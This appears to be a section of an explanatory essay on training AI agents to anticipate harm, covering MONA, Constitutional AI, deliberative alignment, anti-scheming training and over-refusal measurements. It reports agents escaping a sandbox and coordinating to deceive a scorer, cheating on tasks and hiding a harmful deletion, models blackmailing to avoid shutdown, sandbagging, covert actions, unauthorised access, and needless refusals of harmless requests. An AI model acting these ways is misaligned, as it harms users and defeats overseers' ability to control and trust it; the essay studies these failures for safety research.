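If the disk-space agent can't disguise the result, this suggests waiting to see whether anybody misses the files. But if the agent writes the tests, logs or reports that the judge relies on, approving each step in advance seems safer.

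Judging actions by foresight makes a system less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, and a judge using foresight would have discouraged it. Because of this loss of ability, they thought in January 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA. That advice now looks outdated. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. It is unknown whether MONA would have prevented this, but the method was designed to prevent this kind of long, coordinated cheating.

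### How often trained agents still cheat

All the leading models have been extensively retrained, but they differ widely in how much they still misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent.

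| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates can't show which training method works best, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. The estimates are also rough. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of models with similar scores means little. But noise of that size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, so it is evidently possible to train capable agents that don't cheat frequently.

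One of the scenarios closely resembles the disk-space example. In it, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Even a low cheating rate leaves some risk for an agent that works all day. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of such tasks, independently each time, it would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. A developer trying to train away the remaining cheating would face the same shortage of examples as in the disk-space calculation, since the judge would have to review about 125 runs to find one to penalise.

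## Training a model to anticipate harm

Penalizing a harmful output makes it less likely but does not specify a better one. A developer can use a critique, a written policy or a decoder to help the model produce a better output, then train the model to give that output unaided. This distills the help into the model's weights, so a signal that used to come during or after an answer can shape later answers from the first word.

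Models trained this way keep much of the improvement when the critique or policy is no longer in the context. In the most careful comparison, training worked far better when the examples both showed and explained the safe choice. It is much less certain how far the improvement extends to situations unlike those in training.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives an automated prompt to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After another prompt to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi.

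The instructions for critique and revision came from 16 written principles, and the software picked one principle at random for each round. The researchers collected four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, though the first revision usually removed most of the harm. They then fine-tuned a model on the prompts and the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

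The training examples leave out the draft and the critique. If d is a draft, c a critique and y a revised answer to prompt x, the new model learns to approximate

π_new(y | x) = Σ π(d | x) π(c | x, d) π(y | x, d, c)

where the sum covers every possible draft and critique. The new model goes from the prompt to the revised answer in one step, so a critique of one answer has become a disposition that acts before the next.

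Suppose the disk-space agent criticises its own plans and changes nine out of ten planned deletions to archiving. In the revised plans, it deletes unsaved files 2 per cent of the time, asks the user 50 per cent of the time and archives the files 48 per cent of the time. An agent that learned to match the revised plans perfectly would behave the same way in a new conversation without criticising its plans first. Penalising deletions mostly made the agent ask more often, whereas training on revised plans can make it archive more often.

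In a second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle. These choices and human judgements of helpfulness supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the final model more harmless than models trained on human judgements of harm, which the first stage alone had not achieved. Too much of this training made the model preachy, and it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

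Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their answers without writing a critique first. The critique made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally better than its drafts. The model probably learned more from the training about giving better answers than about criticising them.

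### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI trains a model on answers that follow the rules without showing it the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method that also teaches the model the rules and how to reason about them.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The software puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model filters the results.
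3. The software deletes the policy from the prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using a reward model that can read the policy.

The third step trains the policy into the model's weights. The training text cites rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model can reproduce that text only by learning the rules. In one example, a user sends a coded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. Without being instructed to critique its own answer, o1 decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

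According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because these models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) applies the method to covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wrote a short set of rules against covert actions and trained two models to reason about the rules. They then gave both models 26 tests that other researchers had built independently of the training tasks.

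| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The last row uses a different measurement method, so its smaller fall isn't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the training didn't reduce deception more in realistic chats. One possible reason is that the trained models were more likely to recognise a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added this recognition to a model's reasoning, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on signs of a test that are missing in ordinary use.

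Later training may also weaken the habit. In a comment on *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, one of the researchers reports that after further training to improve its abilities, the trained o4-mini deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples in one test, up from none before. The researchers left this result out of the paper because they had not had time to validate it fully.

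Other developers have tried to teach safety reasoning with less damage to a model's abilities. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, lowered a model's score on hard science questions from 49.2 to 47.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning made the model safer than fine-tuning did and kept the score at 49.7. *SAVeR²* (2026), which also rewards safety reasoning, raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen3-4B-Thinking resisted on one benchmark from 84 to 100 per cent, but a model that needlessly refuses many requests could also score 100.

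### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025 Anthropic tested agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent learns that it will be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

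The researchers tried several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 29 million | 3% |
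| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an agent resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet the training made little difference. For the next two rows, the researchers gave the model an instruction while it wrote the examples, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The resulting examples showed the same good behaviour, but with more discussion of the ethics. The researchers found similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 examples each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

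The advice in the last row is much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in the context. Without the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the finding that large models can revise well without a critique, because the researchers removed the revision itself.

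The two kinds of training differed most in separate automated audits for many sorts of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while training on the advice gave the best overall result. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Training on cases close to a test can therefore stop the test from revealing wider faults.

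The researchers' example transcripts suggest that the advice led the model to act on an ethical problem it would have recognised anyway. Without the advice, a model called blackmail a grey area, noted that the stakes were high and went ahead. After the training, a model listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Some described how a character handled self-criticism and stayed calm, which is similar to Baumeister and colleagues' view that a person should anticipate guilt strongly but recover from it quickly. The researchers don't know whether this content matters, or whether any stories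 about kind AIs would have the same effect.

The benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round also rewarded harmlessness, so it was a mild test. Training that rewards finishing a task by any means would be a harder one, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent cheating there.

### How far the habit carries

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is partly compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, when Anthropic had been using the better methods for several generations of models.

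Events in the summer of 2026 support him. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that its own security failed. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Good scores on fictional blackmail tests evidently don't guarantee that a model will act with restraint in a security exercise.

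Training on documents has also had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about aligned AIs and one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about misaligned AIs did make behaviour worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Anthropic's documents may have worked better because they described one character in detail, though the models and tests also differed.

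Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversational audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a narrower success than the one Lindsey doubts, because each method only had to reduce the same fault on a new test. A developer who has trained the disk-space agent not to delete unsaved work should also check how it handles other acts it can't undo, such as sending an email or overwriting a database.

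### Distilling a value-guided decoder

A developer can put a decoder's behaviour into the weights in much the same way, by generating answers with the decoder on and training the model to write them with it off. If q* is the guided policy, the training minimises

L = −Σ q*(y | x) ln π(y | x)

This equals KL(q*‖π) plus a constant, so it is smallest when π = q*. With λ = 3, the trained disk-space agent would keep the decoder's deletion rate of 1.8 per cent without running the decoder.

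Running the same decoder on the trained agent would apply the harm penalty twice, because

p exp(−λV) × exp(−λV) = p exp(−2λV)

Deletion would fall to 0.14 per cent, but the agent would ask 75 per cent of the time, up from 68. A developer who wants to keep the decoder as a backup should therefore use a smaller λ.

A distilled model loses some advantages of a guided decoder. A developer can change λ in a decoder at any time, but has to retrain a distilled model. The decoder's value function also scores each new text as the model writes it, whereas a distilled model has only what it learned from its examples. Few of those examples show how to recover from a dangerous beginning, because guided answers seldom begin that way. The distilled model also learns any errors in the value function, so if the value function underestimates the harm of deletion, the trained agent will delete files too often.

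The loss can be measured more directly when the aid is a policy in the prompt. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave reasoning models (the teachers) a policy and had them write safety reasoning, then trained other models (the students) on that reasoning without the policy. They tested 42 combinations of teacher and student. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. On many of the prompts they failed, most of eight new attempts were safe.

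The student's unsafe answers came from the behaviour that training had changed least, so Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each prompt and chose the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three benchmarks, while choosing at random had almost no effect. The students' scores on maths and general knowledge also fell, by about 8 and 11 per cent. The method also made models safer after reinforcement learning, so choosing among answers can add protection even when a model has already learned to anticipate harm.

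A stronger teacher model did not always produce a safer student. However, a student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general ability when it was trained by a weak teacher with 1.5 billion.

### The wording of foresight without its effect

A model can learn to write about harm without that writing affecting its decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four mid-sized open models that reason before answering. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token could predict with 76 to 88 per cent accuracy whether the model would refuse. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the reasoning texts switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no measurable effect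 on the answer.

These models' early decisions were often wrong, and further reasoning seldom corrected them. But an early decision isn't necessarily a failure of foresight. In Baumeister and colleagues' theory, a twinge of guilt can mark an option as bad before the person imagines anything further, and a trained habit might work the same way. Some requests are also so plainly harmful that they need little thought.

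Ri and colleagues then tested models trained to reason about safety. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused difficult harmful requests and harmless ones. The last column shows d′, calculated from these rates, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two.

| Training | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
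| ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.78 |
| STAIR | 46.2% | 45.3% | 0.02 |

All four methods made the model refuse much more often, but only ThinkSafe and RAPO made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safety reasoning, and RAPO rewards it for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk. RAPO didn't help GPT-OSS-20B in this way. After the same training, that model refused 67.5 per cent of harmless requests and only 56.0 per cent of harmful ones. STAIR combines safety reasoning with search guided by a learned reward, so it is the closest of the four to a distilled decoder. It left Qwen3-8B almost unable to tell harmful and harmless requests apart.

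In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues showed that reasons in the training examples change what a model later does. Ri and colleagues asked whether the reasons a model writes during use affect its answer, so their results don't refute that finding. Training on reasons could improve the weights even if the model's later explanations had no effect on its answers. To test this, researchers could train a model on reasons, stop it from writing any, and see whether the improvement remains.

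A model can also reach the wrong conclusion when it writes out the harm a request might cause. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after harmless training in maths or programming, models sometimes invented innocent assumptions about a user to justify complying with a harmful request. And a model may do its important reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a missing written warning is now weaker evidence that the model foresaw no harm.

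### Cases the rules don't cover

Policy writers can write rules only for harms they have thought of. The rules against covert actions are meant to cover the rest by requiring the model to assume that an uncertain case is a violation. This protects against unforeseen harms, but in ordinary use it would probably also cause needless refusals.

Training a model to reason about rules seems to help it respond safely when familiar harmful requests are disguised in new ways. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on policy-based reasoning with models given traditional safety training. None of the reasoning examples were jailbreaks, but the Mixtral model trained on them responded safely to 94.0 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 67.0 per cent after traditional training. For Qwen, the figures were 95.4 and 59.5 per cent.

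A new kind of harm is harder for a model to anticipate. The disk-space agent may have learned never to delete unsaved work, and may apply that rule even when a user calls deletion "tidying". But if it synchronises two folders and an old version of a file replaces the new one, it might not connect this with the rule. A rule taught with its purpose, such as protecting work that nobody can recover, is more likely to cover both cases. This is a good argument for teaching the reasons for rules, though the failures Lindsey describes show that developers can't assume the model will make the connection.

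### Separating the reasoning from the data

Most of these studies can't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because they also changed the examples. Deliberative alignment adds reasoning, new answers and a new reward all at once. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* has a comparison group, but a model that reasons about a policy will probably also write different answers. In that study, reasoning from a single model made student models about as safe as reasoning that several agents had worked out together, but led to many more needless refusals.

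The dilemma comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closest to isolating the effect of the reasons, because both sets of examples showed good behaviour and the result held when the sets were the same size. But the added instruction may also have made the answers more careful in other ways. A stricter experiment would keep the requests and final actions identical and give one group of models relevant reasons and another irrelevant text of the same length. This control is useful because Zhao and colleagues, who used a similar one for predicted harms, found that irrelevant text could also raise a safety score.
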